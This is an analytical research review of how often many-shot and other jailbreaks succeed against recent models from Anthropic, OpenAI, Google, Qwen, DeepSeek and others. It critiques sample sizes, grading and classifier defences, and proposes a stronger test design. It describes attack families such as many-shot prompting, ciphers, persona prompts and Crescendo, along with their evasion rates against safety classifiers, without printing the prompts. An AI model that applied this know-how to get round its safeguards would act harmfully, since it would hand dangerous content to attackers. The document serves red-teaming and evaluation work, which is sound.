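The improved version focused on chemical weapons. In automated tests with jailbreaks not seen in training, the protected model refused more than 95% of attempts, compared with 14% without classifiers. On real Claude.ai traffic, refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about four in every thousand requests. This is a good balance between protection and added refusals. However, the 95% figure covers all kinds of jailbreak together, with no separate rate for many-shot prompts.

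It also covers only a narrow range of harm. Most of the requests in the 2024 many-shot experiments concerned harms such as hatred, deception and discrimination, which a chemical weapons classifier is not designed to block. A provider could write a broader constitution, but the line between acceptable and harmful is less clear in those areas, so false refusals would probably increase.

Anthropic has since developed a successor, described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Persic and colleagues, 2026). It includes probes, small detectors that read the main model's internal activity, and exchange classifiers, which judge a prompt and its reply together. The British and American government AI institutes and the research organisation FAR.AI tested versions of it. An exchange classifier can spot a reply that looks harmless when read without the prompt. But it also has to read the long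 prompt, so it loses some of an output-only classifier's advantage against high-volume input.

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) provide a more recent check on Anthropic's defences in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*. They collected 28 jailbreaks from paid testers, government institutes and published research, and applied them to five Claude models from Haiku 4.5 to Opus 4.6. They say most of these do not defeat current production classifiers.

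This is only weak evidence about volumetric attacks. Nineteen of the 28 jailbreaks disguise the request with a cipher, and only one is a many-shot attack, which uses a series of harmless classification tasks. The set contains neither the standard many-shot attack nor long-context saturation. Zhu and colleagues report that most jailbreaks clustered near zero evasion, but they do not discuss the many-shot one separately.

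One test measured evasion with 25 harmful biology requests on the three models that Anthropic protects with these classifiers. One attack, which a computer program had optimised against the classifiers, evaded them 92% to 100% of the time. Another succeeded 84% of the time on two of the models, and some complex ciphers succeeded 52% to 92% of the time. Each request accounts for four percentage points, so small differences between these figures mean little. Still, the classifiers do not stop a skilled attacker with enough resources, even if they stop most ready-made jailbreaks.

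A long or complicated jailbreak can also make a model's answers worse, but Zhu and colleagues advise developers not to count on this to make a capable model less useful to an attacker. They compared scores on harmless biology questions with and without each jailbreak. The more tokens a jailbreak added, the more the scores tended to fall (a rank correlation of 0.69, where 1 would be a perfect match in order). But the average loss was 33.1% for Haiku 4.5 and only 7.7% for Opus 4.6 at its highest reasoning setting. Zhu and colleagues also cite Nikolić and colleagues (2025), who found that older models lost almost none of their ability under many-shot jailbreaking.

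## How much does success differ between providers?

Failure-First found low success rates for volumetric attacks on all four providers for which it had enough data: 0% for Anthropic and Google, 6.7% for Alibaba's Qwen models and 11.1% for OpenAI. One successful attempt on Qwen and one on OpenAI could account for the whole difference. Few other tests give a many-shot success rate for each provider, and success rates vary more between separate studies of one company's models than between the four providers in Failure-First's data.

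### Failure-First's results by provider

Failure-First's *Report #181*, *Provider Safety Fingerprints*, compares how often each family of attacks worked on each provider's models. It excludes models whose safety training was deliberately removed. Of the roughly 117,000 remaining results in the project's database, only 2,653 were labelled with an attack family, and the six providers in the table account for 795 of those. The table shows broad success rates, with a dash where there were fewer than five results.

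| Provider | Models | All attacks | Volumetric | Encoding | Persona | Multi-turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1 | 8.1% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 71.4% |
| Google | 2 | 15.3% | 0% | 0% | 7.7% | 40.0% |
| OpenAI | 1 | 20.2% | 11.1% | 14.3% | 8.3% | 75.0% |
| Meta | 3 | 28.2% | – | – | – | – |
| Alibaba (Qwen) | 2 | 52.1% | 6.7% | 42.9% | 66.7% | 81.8% |
| DeepSeek | 2 | 67.8% | – | – | 0% | 79.1% |

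The comparison includes only one model from Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and one from OpenAI, GPT-5.2, so it can't show whether other models from those companies behave the same way. For the other four providers, the report gives the number of models but not their names.

It also doesn't give the number of volumetric attempts on each provider. OpenAI's 11.1% would fit one success in nine attempts, and Qwen's 6.7% would fit one in 15, although 2 in 18 and 2 in 30 would give the same percentages. With the smaller numbers, one more success on Qwen would raise its rate to 13.3%, above OpenAI's, so the order of these two providers is very weak evidence of a real difference between them.

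OpenAI's figure of 11.1% is also hard to reconcile with another of the project's tests. Failure-First ran 64 jailbreak prompts, eight of them many-shot, on GPT-5.2 through OpenAI's coding tool Codex. A language model judged the replies and found no full or partial compliance. A rate of 11.1% requires at least nine attempts, so *Report #181* must include volumetric attempts from outside this test. The report also uses keyword matching where no model has judged a reply, a method that had wrongly counted 75% of the 64 replies as successes. The one apparent success on GPT-5.2 could therefore be a grading error.

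The attacks' zero success rate against Anthropic may partly reflect its filters. When Failure-First ran the same 64 prompts on Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic's service blocked 18 of them before they reached the model. Ten of those were encoded requests, and the project doesn't report how many of the other eight were many-shot prompts. Blocking a prompt protects users as well as a refusal does, but it doesn't show how the model would have responded.

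### Why Qwen's low rate stands out

A low volumetric rate is unsurprising for a provider whose models resist most other attacks. If volumetric attacks worked on Claude as often as the average attack, 8.1% of the time, there would still be a 43% chance that ten attempts would all fail. At OpenAI's overall rate of 20.2%, nine attempts would produce about two successes on average, and the reported rate is consistent with one.

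Qwen is different because just over half of all attacks on its models succeeded. At that rate, 15 volumetric attempts should have produced about eight successes. If the attempts were independent, the chance of getting one or none would be about 3 in 10,000. So the volumetric prompts do seem to have been less effective than the other attacks on Qwen.

An attack's age alone did not protect Qwen models against it. Persona attacks, which Failure-First dates to 2022, succeeded on Qwen 66.7% of the time, and encoding attacks, which it dates to 2023, succeeded 42.9% of the time. Both are older than many-shot jailbreaking, which it dates to 2024. This counts against Failure-First's suggestion that providers defend well against volumetric attacks because these attacks are among the oldest and most studied jailbreaks.

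The project also concludes that volumetric attacks have low success rates "even on permissive providers". Only Qwen's results support that conclusion. Attacks on DeepSeek had the highest overall success rate, but neither DeepSeek nor Meta had enough volumetric results to report.

Other researchers have had much more success with long prompts on Qwen models. Chen and colleagues reached a 39.5% success rate on Qwen2.5-7B with up to 256 examples, and Kim and colleagues reached 92% on the same model with 512. Alibaba may have improved its later models, but Failure-First's prompts may also have been weaker.

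The overall rates are themselves uncertain. Wedd (2026), in *The State of Adversarial AI Safety 2026*, gives another set that uses only verdicts from language models, and some of the figures are very different:

| Provider | *Report #181* | Wedd's annual report |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 8.1% | 11.0% |
| Google | 15.3% | 16.6% |
| OpenAI | 20.2% | 38.3% |
| Alibaba (Qwen) | 52.1% | 43.8% |
| DeepSeek | 67.8% | 55.7% |

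Qwen's volumetric rate is far below its overall rate in either column. But in the annual report, Qwen is only slightly more vulnerable overall than OpenAI, so the two no longer look like a permissive provider and a strict one. The two documents cover different sets of results, and neither adjusts the overall rates for the mix of attacks, so a provider that faced more multi-turn attacks would look more vulnerable for that reason alone.

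### The pooled figure and the pilot

Wedd's annual report, dated March 2026, also pools volumetric attempts across providers. Of 66 attempts, two produced full compliance and one produced partial compliance, a success rate of 3.0% by the strict measure and 4.5% by the broad one. Volumetric attacks rank seventh of nine families on both measures, above only persona attacks (1.2% by the broad measure) and prompt injection, which failed in all 14 attempts. Multi-turn attacks have the highest broad rate, at 38.7%.

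Volumetric attacks could often work on a particular provider even though their average success rate is 4.5%, especially as that average comes from only 66 attempts. The pooled rate for persona attacks comes from far more attempts (1,210), yet it is below the 66.7% that *Report #181* gives for persona attacks on Qwen. Different grading may explain part of that gap.

Failure-First's only many-shot results for Meta and DeepSeek models come from a small pilot. Many-shot prompts succeeded in none of five attempts on Llama 3.2, a Meta model with 3.2 billion parameters, and in one of five on a version of DeepSeek-R1 with 1.5 billion. Failure-First ran both models on its own computer, so no provider's filters could interfere. Across all five kinds of attack in the pilot, Llama complied in 4 of 25 attempts and DeepSeek-R1 in 9 of 25.

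The small DeepSeek-R1 does not represent DeepSeek's main models well. DeepSeek made it by training a small Qwen model on the full R1's output, and Wedd reports that this process does not pass on the larger model's safety behaviour.

It's also unclear whether *Report #181* includes the pilot. The pilot made five many-shot attempts on each model, which should have been just enough for the report to give rates for Meta and DeepSeek, but it gives neither. Three of the pilot's five persona attacks on DeepSeek-R1 succeeded, while *Report #181* gives a persona rate of 0% for DeepSeek. Either the pilot results are missing from the later data or the project changed some of the labels and verdicts.

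A later ranking by Failure-First covers 104 techniques with at least ten graded results each. The ten most effective have broad success rates from 51% to 85%, and none is a many-shot or long-context attack. This is consistent with the low pooled rate, but the ranking does not break results down by provider.

### Is the provider the right thing to compare?

Wedd argues that the provider matters more than the model. In his data, overall attack success rates ranged from 11.0% for Anthropic to 61.1% for Liquid, a smaller developer. Across 24 models of known size, the number of parameters correlated only weakly with success (r = −0.14), which could easily be chance.

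Success rates vary widely between companies, but this does not show that models from the same company share the same weaknesses. The annual report's summary claims that they do, citing correlations of 0.24 to 0.43 between models' responses to the same prompts. But those correlations are between different companies' models: 0.43 for Anthropic and OpenAI, 0.29 for Anthropic and Google, and 0.24 for OpenAI and Google. They show that prompts that fail on one company's models tend to fail on another's.

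"Provider" is especially ambiguous for open models, because anyone can modify one and offer it to the public. Wedd reports broad success rates of 25% to 65% for Llama models with Meta's own instruction tuning, but 100% for every version that someone else had fine-tuned. A good result for Meta therefore does not apply to every service that uses a Llama model.

*Report #181* tested only one model each from Anthropic and OpenAI, so it cannot separate the effect of the company from that of the model. Its volumetric results are best read as results for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 as their companies served them at the time.

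### Adversa AI's many-shot results

The security company Adversa AI published the largest set of many-shot attempts on recent models in *100 AI Models against IICL attack* (May 2026). Many-shot jailbreaking succeeded in 1.6% of attempts pooled across many vendors' models. A similar attack with only five examples succeeded in 1.1%.

Each entry in the survey is one model with extended reasoning either on or off, so a model can appear twice. Adversa AI tried each attack 25 times per entry, sending five harmful requests five times each. A language model judged the replies. The company counted partial compliance as a success if the reply contained harmful content, so its figures are closer to Failure-First's broad rates than to the strict ones.

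The many-shot prompts contained 20 examples. Adversa AI acknowledges that this is at the low end of the range Anthropic's researchers tested in 2024, and calls its result a lower bound on what a tuned attack could achieve. The company used many-shot jailbreaking only for comparison with its own attack, so it had little reason to make the many-shot version as strong as possible.

An appendix gives separate many-shot rates for 14 entries:

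| Company | Entries | Attempts | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 5 | 125 | 0 |
| Ant Group | 2 | 50 | 0 |
| Tencent | 2 | 50 | 0 |
| Zhipu | 2 | 50 | 0 |
| Moonshot | 1 | 25 | 0 |
| OpenAI | 1 | 25 | 0 |
| Xiaomi | 1 | 25 | 0 |

OpenAI's entry is GPT-5 with reasoning set to the minimum. The appendix gives no many-shot rate for Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI or Mistral. Adversa AI describes the 14 entries as those most vulnerable to its own attack, but that attack succeeded more often against Mistral's models and xAI's Grok 3 than against several of the listed entries. Including them could have shown whether generally permissive models are also vulnerable to many-shot prompts.

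All 350 attempts listed in the breakdown failed, so every success behind the pooled 1.6% must have come from models outside it. Those successes could be spread across many models or concentrated in very few. For example, 1.6% of 2,500 attempts is 40 successes, which could all come from two models that each complied in 20 of 25 attempts.

The number of attempts behind the pooled rate is also unclear. According to the main text, the comparison covered all 100 entries, which would require 2,500 attempts per attack. But the paper reports a total of 5,216 attempts for the five comparison attacks, or about 1,040 each, enough for roughly 42 entries. The success rates are inconsistent too, since the five pooled rates average about 3.3%, while another appendix gives 7.0% for the set of comparison attacks. The 1.6% is therefore only a rough figure.

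Adversa AI accessed all 14 listed entries through OpenRouter, an intermediary that passes requests to many companies' models, and could not rule out that moderation along the way affected its results. This matters when comparing providers because a refusal might come from the model, its provider or a service in between.

The DeepSeek results still fill part of the gap in *Report #181*. None of the five DeepSeek entries, which include the recent V4 Pro and V4 Flash, complied when given 20 examples. Chen and colleagues, however, succeeded 12.1% of the time on DeepSeek-V3 with 256 examples. The two findings are compatible if the attack needs more than 20 examples to have much effect on DeepSeek's models.

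### Other tests of recent models

Several broader tests compare recent models from the main providers, but they mostly measure other attacks. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), by Timm, Struppek and colleagues at the research organisation FAR.AI, comes closest to including many-shot jailbreaking. The team built attacks by combining techniques from a set of 67. One technique adds invented earlier turns in which the assistant complied, which is many-shot jailbreaking with only a few examples.

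Timm and colleagues tried 1,000 random combinations and 500 chosen by an experienced tester. The requests covered five areas: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological or nuclear weapons, explosive weapons, and cyberattacks. A combination counted as a "universal" jailbreak if it worked on more than 75% of the requests in at least one area. The table gives the number of universal jailbreaks for the four flagship models tested in July 2026.

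| Provider | Model | Random combinations (of 1,000) | Chosen combinations (of 500) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 |
| xAI | Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 |

These differences are far larger than those in Failure-First's volumetric results. Each attack also used other techniques, so the differences do not show how much the invented examples contributed. A combination that worked on half the requests would not count as universal, so some attempts may have succeeded even where the result is zero.

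The providers also rank differently in *Report #181*, where Google had a slightly lower overall rate than OpenAI. The models and attacks were different, so the results don't necessarily conflict. But the difference in rankings makes it risky to use an old ranking to predict how a provider's next model will behave.

Qwen's position changes even more. *aiXamine* (2026) scores models from 0 to 100 for resistance to three kinds of jailbreak, none of them many-shot. One of these, PAIR, keeps rewriting a request until the model complies. Two Qwen3.5 models scored 98 and 99 against it, compared with 96 for Claude 4.5, 75 for GPT-5, 38 for Grok 4.1, 20 for Gemini 3 and 11 for DeepSeek-R1.

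High scores on public tests may not carry over to new attacks. Wedd found that the smaller Qwen3-8b complied with 15.3% of requests from AdvBench, the public test set, but with 98.3% of prompts from attack families not in any public dataset. He concludes that the model had probably learned to recognise AdvBench. That could be right, but the unfamiliar prompts also used different attacks, which may have been stronger.

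Persona prompts have been public for longer than many-shot prompts, and they still worked on the Qwen models in *Report #181*. Familiarity is therefore not a convincing explanation for the low success rate of volumetric attacks on Qwen.

Cisco's *Proprietary Problems* reports low success rates for single-turn attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 (2.19%) and GPT-5.4 (2.74%). These rates are averages over many kinds of attack. Cisco found that successful single-turn attacks were concentrated in a few procedures, such as soft paraphrasing and the use of system prompts. It does not highlight many-shot prompts, but that alone does not show that they failed.

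Multi-turn attacks in Cisco's tests succeeded 11.16% of the time on Claude Opus 4.5 and 24.68% on GPT-5.4. In *Report #181*, the corresponding rates for earlier models from the same companies were 71.4% and 75.0%. Both companies may have improved their defences, but the tests also differed, and these figures do not show how much each factor contributed.

Many-shot results vary as much within a single company's models as between companies. *Report #181* measured a 0% success rate for volumetric attacks on Google, but Chen and colleagues measured 10.7% on Gemini 2.5 Flash with 256 examples, and Shah and colleagues reached 50% on the older Gemini 2.0 Flash. Published rates for Qwen range from 6.7% to 92%. It will be hard to tell differences between companies from differences between tests until someone gives the same long prompts to current models from every provider.

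The 2024 tests by Anthropic and Meta don't fill this gap, because they covered models that are now old. The o1 models that Zaremba and colleagues tested are also old.

The table below lists the recent tests with separate rates for many-shot or volumetric attacks, along with the pooled figures. All the rates from *Report #181* are broad. The table does not cover system cards, the safety documents that developers publish with new models, so a missing rate may still have been measured.

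| Provider | Model | Test | Attempts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Failure-First, *Report #181* | Not stated (at least 5) | 0% |
| Google | Two unnamed models | Failure-First, *Report #181* | Not stated (at least 5) | 0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.2 | Failure-First, *Report #181* | Not stated (at least 9) | 11.1% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5, minimal reasoning | Adversa AI, 20 examples | 25 | 0% |
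| Alibaba | Two unnamed Qwen models | Failure-First, *Report #181* | Not stated (at least 15) | 6.7% |
| Meta | Llama 3.2, 3.2 billion parameters | Failure-First pilot | 5 | 0% |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-R1, 1.5 billion parameters | Failure-First pilot | 5 | 20% |
| DeepSeek | V3.1, V3.2, V4 Flash, V4 Pro and R1-0528 | Adversa AI, 20 examples | 125 | 0% |
| Ant Group, Moonshot, Tencent, Xiaomi and Zhipu | Eight entries | Adversa AI, 20 examples | 200 | 0% |
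| xAI | – | No separate rate in these tests | – | – |
| Mistral | – | No separate rate in these tests | – | – |
| Several, pooled | Not listed | Wedd, March 2026 | 66 | 3.0% strict, 4.5% broad |
| Many, pooled | Up to 100 entries | Adversa AI, 20 examples | About 1,040 or 2,500 | 1.6% |

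## How much do the low success rates prove?

A small number of volumetric prompts rarely worked on a few models, but this does not show that those models would withstand a full-length attack. Prompt length is a bigger problem than sample size. Most of the prompts were probably short, and many probably contained only eight examples, too few to work reliably even on a model known to be vulnerable.

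### What the sample sizes allow

Failure-First's *Report #181* gives a confidence interval for each provider's overall success rate but not for the separate attack families. Calculating those intervals requires inferring the counts from the percentages. The smallest counts that fit are one success in nine attempts for OpenAI and one in 15 for Qwen. A rate of 0% fits any number of attempts, so for Anthropic and Google we know only that there were at least five, the project's minimum. Anthropic and OpenAI each have 99 labelled results, so they may have received much the same prompts, which makes nine attempts a reasonable guess for Anthropic too.

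A confidence interval is a range of true success rates that are reasonably compatible with an observed result. The usual textbook formula breaks down with so few attempts. For one success in nine it gives a range of −9% to 32%, and for none in nine it gives exactly 0%, as if there were no uncertainty. The Wilson interval avoids both faults:

[p + z²/2n ± z · √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

- p is the observed success rate.
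- n is the number of attempts.
- z is 1.96 for a 95% interval, so z² is about 3.84.

For one success in nine, p is 0.111 and z²/n is 0.427. The interval's midpoint is (0.111 + 0.213) / 1.427, or 0.227, and the margin is 1.96 × √(0.0110 + 0.0119) / 1.427, or 0.208, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to about 44%. When every attempt fails, the upper limit simplifies to z²/(n + z²), which for nine attempts is 3.84/12.84, or 30%.

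| Published rate | Count | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 11.1% | 1 of 9 (inferred) | 2.0% to 43.5% |
| OpenAI, 11.1% | 2 of 18 (also possible) | 3.1% to 32.8% |
| Qwen, 6.7% | 1 of 15 (inferred) | 1.2% to 29.8% |
| Qwen, 6.7% | 2 of 30 (also possible) | 1.8% to 21.3% |
| Anthropic or Google, 0% | 0 of 5 (the minimum) | 0% to 43.4% |
| Anthropic or Google, 0% | 0 of 9 (a guess) | 0% to 29.9% |
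| All providers pooled, 4.5% | 3 of 66 (published) | 1.6% to 12.5% |

The providers' intervals overlap almost completely. If OpenAI's and Anthropic's models were equally vulnerable and each faced nine prompts, a single success would have been as likely to occur on one provider's models as on the other's.

The true counts can't be much larger. The percentages for OpenAI's six other attack families require at least 58 of its 99 results, so at a rate of one in nine, there were at most 36 volumetric attempts. Even four successes in 36 would give an interval of 4% to 25%.

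Wedd writes in the annual report that the project does not make claims based on fewer than 20 samples. The most likely sample counts for OpenAI and Qwen are both below 20. *Report #181* does call its results preliminary signals, though, and says the samples are too small for significance tests between providers.

Qwen is the only permissive provider with a volumetric rate. The upper limit of that rate is about 30%, well below 44%, the lower limit of the success rate for all attacks on Qwen together. This supports the conclusion that volumetric prompts worked less well on Qwen than other attacks did, but it cannot show whether Qwen's defences or weak prompts were responsible.

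### How strong were the prompts?

*Report #181* doesn't give the number of shots or tokens in its volumetric prompts, but it says most of its labelled results come from a few of the project's datasets. One of these, Jailbreak Archaeology, includes many-shot prompts and is probably the main source.

Failure-First's account of the test and its dataset page both give a total of 64 prompts for that dataset, but the account lists eight many-shot prompts and the dataset page lists ten. Failure-First limited these prompts to eight shots each to fit small models.

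The project then ran all 64 prompts on GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which accept far longer inputs. Unless someone rewrote the prompts first, these models also received only eight examples, or about 2,700 tokens at 340 tokens per example. Failure-First's timeline lists a 128-shot technique, so the database may also contain longer prompts, but the project gives no separate success rate for them.

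Claude 2.0 was vulnerable in the 2024 experiments, but how often the attack worked depended heavily on the length of the prompt. With eight dialogues, the model gave harmful replies to an average of 0.6% of malicious requests across the four categories. At that rate, nine attempts would all fail about 95% of the time. With 128 dialogues, the average was 46%, and nine attempts would all fail about 0.4% of the time, so nine attempts with long prompts would have been quite informative.

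The results may also cover only many-shot attacks, which are half of the volumetric family. Wedd's results table labels the family "Volumetric (many-shot)", and neither description of the archaeology dataset has a category for long-context saturation. The low rates are therefore not good evidence about attacks that use harmless padding.

Failure-First used fixed prompts in the archaeology test and describes no step in which a tester revised a prompt after a refusal, as a real attacker could. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies reports that his team jailbroke every frontier model it tried, although better defences had made the work much harder. The team has tested safeguards with most of the leading AI companies. Its results show that a model can resist a set of fixed prompts and still be vulnerable to skilled people with time, but they are not evidence that volumetric attacks work, because the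 team could use any method.

Adversa AI's many-shot test was stronger, but its 20 examples would total only roughly 6,800 tokens if they were of similar length. The company chose 20 to keep the cost comparable with that of its own attack, which uses far fewer examples. Repeating the same five requests also weakens the evidence. After 25 failures on a model, the upper limit on the success rate would be 13% if all the attempts were independent, but 43% if the outcome depended entirely on the request, because there would then be only five independent results.

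### How reliable was the grading?

*Report #181* uses keyword matching when no language model has judged a reply. Failure-First had Claude Haiku 4.5 check replies that this method had marked as successes, and Haiku confirmed only 20.1% of them as full or partial compliance. The report's "over-report rate" of 79.9% is therefore the share of those checked replies that Haiku did not confirm, not the share of all verdicts that were wrong.

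The error rate depends on the sample. The 79.9% comes from Failure-First's analysis of 1,840 results. Failure-First put the rate at 67% for a set of 4,875 results and at 88% in a preprint announcement. In each case, the errors occur because the method looks for features such as step-by-step formatting, which a long, careful refusal can also have.

These errors mostly make attacks look more successful than they were. If OpenAI's or Qwen's one apparent success came from a keyword match, it would have between a 12% and 33% chance of being genuine, based on the three error rates. Keyword matching less often mistakes a success for a refusal. In the preprint's data, a language model confirmed 95% of the refusals the keyword method had identified. At that rate, we would expect fewer than one missed success among OpenAI's eight inferred failures or Qwen's 14.

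Keyword errors are therefore unlikely to explain why the volumetric rates are low, though they make the ranking of providers even less trustworthy.

Language models also make mistakes when grading replies. Wedd reports that a 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, one of the project's secondary graders, wrongly flagged 30.8% of replies in a harmless control set. Failure-First also describes a "grading crisis" in which a Qwen3 model classified replies poorly. The main grader, Haiku, is a stronger model, but the project has not checked its grades across the whole database against human labels.

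After *Report #181*, Failure-First had Haiku grade the 2,699 results that no language model had graded yet. This lowered the overall success rates by one to two percentage points. Wedd's pooled volumetric rate of 4.5% uses only grades from language models, so it is a better figure than the separate provider rates.

One of the project's labels could include successful attacks. In the archaeology test, "hallucination refusal" meant that a model had invented harmless content, such as a false decoding of an encoded request. In the annual report, the same label means that a reply sounds like a refusal but contains harmful material. The broad success rate excludes these replies, and including them raises the overall rate from 43.5% to 55.3% in a set of 4,463 results. Wedd does not say how many volumetric replies had this label, so the rate of harmful replies could be higher than 4.5%.

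### Blocked prompts

Anthropic's service blocked 18 of the 64 archaeology prompts, so only 46 reached Claude Sonnet 4.5. Yet Wedd's annual report gives this model a 0% success rate over 62 attempts with standard attacks. If those attempts come from the archaeology test, as their number suggests, the report counted at least 16 blocked prompts as failed attacks.

The eight blocked prompts that were not encoded could be the eight many-shot prompts. If so, the test provides no evidence about how Claude itself responds to the attack. Failure-First could settle this by publishing the list of blocked prompts.

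Counting a prompt blocked by a filter as a failed attack misleads anyone who plans to use the same model through another company, which may not apply that filter.

### A larger test of the same models

Volumetric attacks looked weak in *Report #181* partly because multi-turn attacks did much better, succeeding 71.4% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 75.0% on GPT-5.2. When Cisco tested the same two models in May 2026, multi-turn attacks succeeded only 12.97% and 23.50% of the time. Across the five Claude models Cisco tested, the rates ranged from 11% to 16%.

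Chance is unlikely to explain Anthropic's 71.4% success rate. That rate must represent five successes in seven attempts, because the next count that fits is ten in 14, and *Report #181* implies only eight successes for Anthropic across all attack families. If the true rate were 12.97%, five or more successes in seven attempts would happen about six times in 10,000.

Cisco and Failure-First probably counted different things. Cisco ran 6,986 attacks in 1,456 conversations, an average of 4.8 per conversation, and reported the share of attacks that succeeded. If each attack on Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an independent 12.97% chance of success, at least one would succeed in about 49% of conversations. By the same calculation, the figure for GPT-5.2 would be about 72%, close to Failure-First's 75.0%. *Report #181* does not specify whether Failure-First counted a whole conversation as one attempt, but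 if it did, this difference alone could account for much of the gap. Attacks within one conversation are not independent, so the actual figures per conversation are probably lower.

Other differences point in various directions:

- **Partial compliance.** Failure-First counted it as success and relied partly on keyword verdicts, both of which tend to raise the rate. Cisco used a yes-or-no verdict on whether the attacker had achieved the objective.
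- **Strategy.** Cisco's attacker could adapt to the model's replies and used five strategies. The gradual escalation of Crescendo had the lowest average success rate of the five, at 20.04%, so a heavier use of Crescendo would not explain Failure-First's high rates.
- **Format.** In the archaeology test, Failure-First ran the Crescendo prompts on these two models as single messages, and almost none succeeded. The high rates in *Report #181* must come from other runs, perhaps from the project's separate Crescendo dataset.

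The number of tries also affects the comparison with volumetric attacks, because a multi-turn attacker gets several tries within a conversation while a volumetric prompt gets one. With 4.8 independent tries, an attack that works 4.5% of the time would succeed at least once in about 20% of cases. That is still below the multi-turn rates in *Report #181*, but the gap is much smaller.

Adversa AI's survey included 5,216 comparison attempts, which are too few for 100 entries, and according to one passage, the comparison covered only the most vulnerable ones. Adversa AI's online ranking also lists 250 attempts per entry for its main attack, which would use up the survey's total of 24,956 and leave none for the comparison.

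The overall success rate of 7.0% for the comparison attacks is higher than any of the five separate rates, which is impossible for an average. Grading is probably not the cause, since two independent judges agreed on 98.1% of the replies. The 350 failures listed model by model could still be accurate, but the company needs to explain the pooled many-shot rate of 1.6%.

### Are volumetric attacks too old to work?

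In Failure-First's timeline, only attacks on a model's visible reasoning are newer than volumetric attacks. This conflicts with its suggestion that volumetric attacks rarely work because they are among the oldest families.

An attack's age is a poor guide to its success. Wedd finds that newer attacks tend to work better, and success rates in the annual report rise from 0.8% for the main persona prompts of 2022 to 15.5% for ciphers from 2023, 24.8% for Crescendo from 2024 and 31.8% for reasoning attacks from 2025. But this sequence leaves out two other techniques from 2024. Many-shot prompts succeeded 4.5% of the time, and Skeleton Key, which asks a model to add a warning to harmful answers instead of refusing, belongs to a family that succeeded 12.1% of the time. Both rates are lower than the 2023 ciphers' rate.

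Failure-First's other suggestion, that these attacks are among the most studied, is more plausible. Anthropic published possible defences with the attack in 2024, and Meta trained its Llama 3 models against it. But Crescendo has also been public since 2024, and multi-turn attacks still have the highest broad success rate in Wedd's data. Many-shot prompts may be easier to train against because their repeated pattern is more obvious than a gradual escalation. This idea cannot be tested with the archaeology results, because prompts with eight examples would probably have failed even without a special defence.

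### A test that would settle the question

A better test would start with a model known to be vulnerable, such as Qwen2.5-7B, on which Kim and colleagues reached a 92% success rate with 512 examples. If a new set of prompts fails on that model too, its failure on Claude or GPT is weak evidence that those models resist volumetric attacks.

The tester would then send the same requests to current models from each provider, with 0, 8, 32, 128 and 512 examples. Prompts of the same length containing harmless examples or plain padding would show whether the harmful examples matter or only the amount of text. The tester should complete all the runs within a short period, through each provider's own interface, and separately record every prompt that a filter blocks. Including open models without filters would help show how much protection comes from the models themselves.

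The necessary sample size depends on the claim:

| Claim to support | Attempts needed at each length |
|---|---|
| The true rate is below 5% | 73, with no successes |
| The true rate is below 1% | 381, with no successes |
| One provider's rate is 5% and another's is 10% | About 430 per provider, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference |

The test should use different requests, each used once, rather than a few repeated many times. Some should come from a private set, because a model may have learned to refuse public ones. With 430 requests and 340 tokens per example, the many-shot prompts alone would come to about 100 million tokens per provider, which would be expensive for a small project.

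Two independent language models should grade every reply with the provider's name hidden, and people should check a random sample that includes apparent refusals. The results should give separate counts for full compliance, partial compliance, refusals, blocked prompts and unusable replies.

Fixed prompts alone would still underestimate a determined attacker, so the test also needs skilled people who can revise their prompts within a set budget. This part could follow FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), which estimates the cost of finding a reliable jailbreak and reports none below about $14,000 for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. A similar estimate for volumetric attacks alone would be more useful to a provider than a success rate for one set of prompts.

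The pattern of results would then distinguish between the main explanations:

| Result for a provider | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Almost no successes at any length, and few blocked prompts | The model itself resists the attack |
| Almost no successes, but the service blocks most long prompts | The filter provides much of the protection |
| Few successes with 8 examples, many with 128 or 512 | Short prompts produced the earlier low rates |
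| Success rises equally with harmful examples and plain padding | Length matters more than the content |

Failure-First could remove some of the uncertainty without running a new test. It already has the replies behind its figures and could publish the number of attempts, the length of each prompt and the final verdicts.
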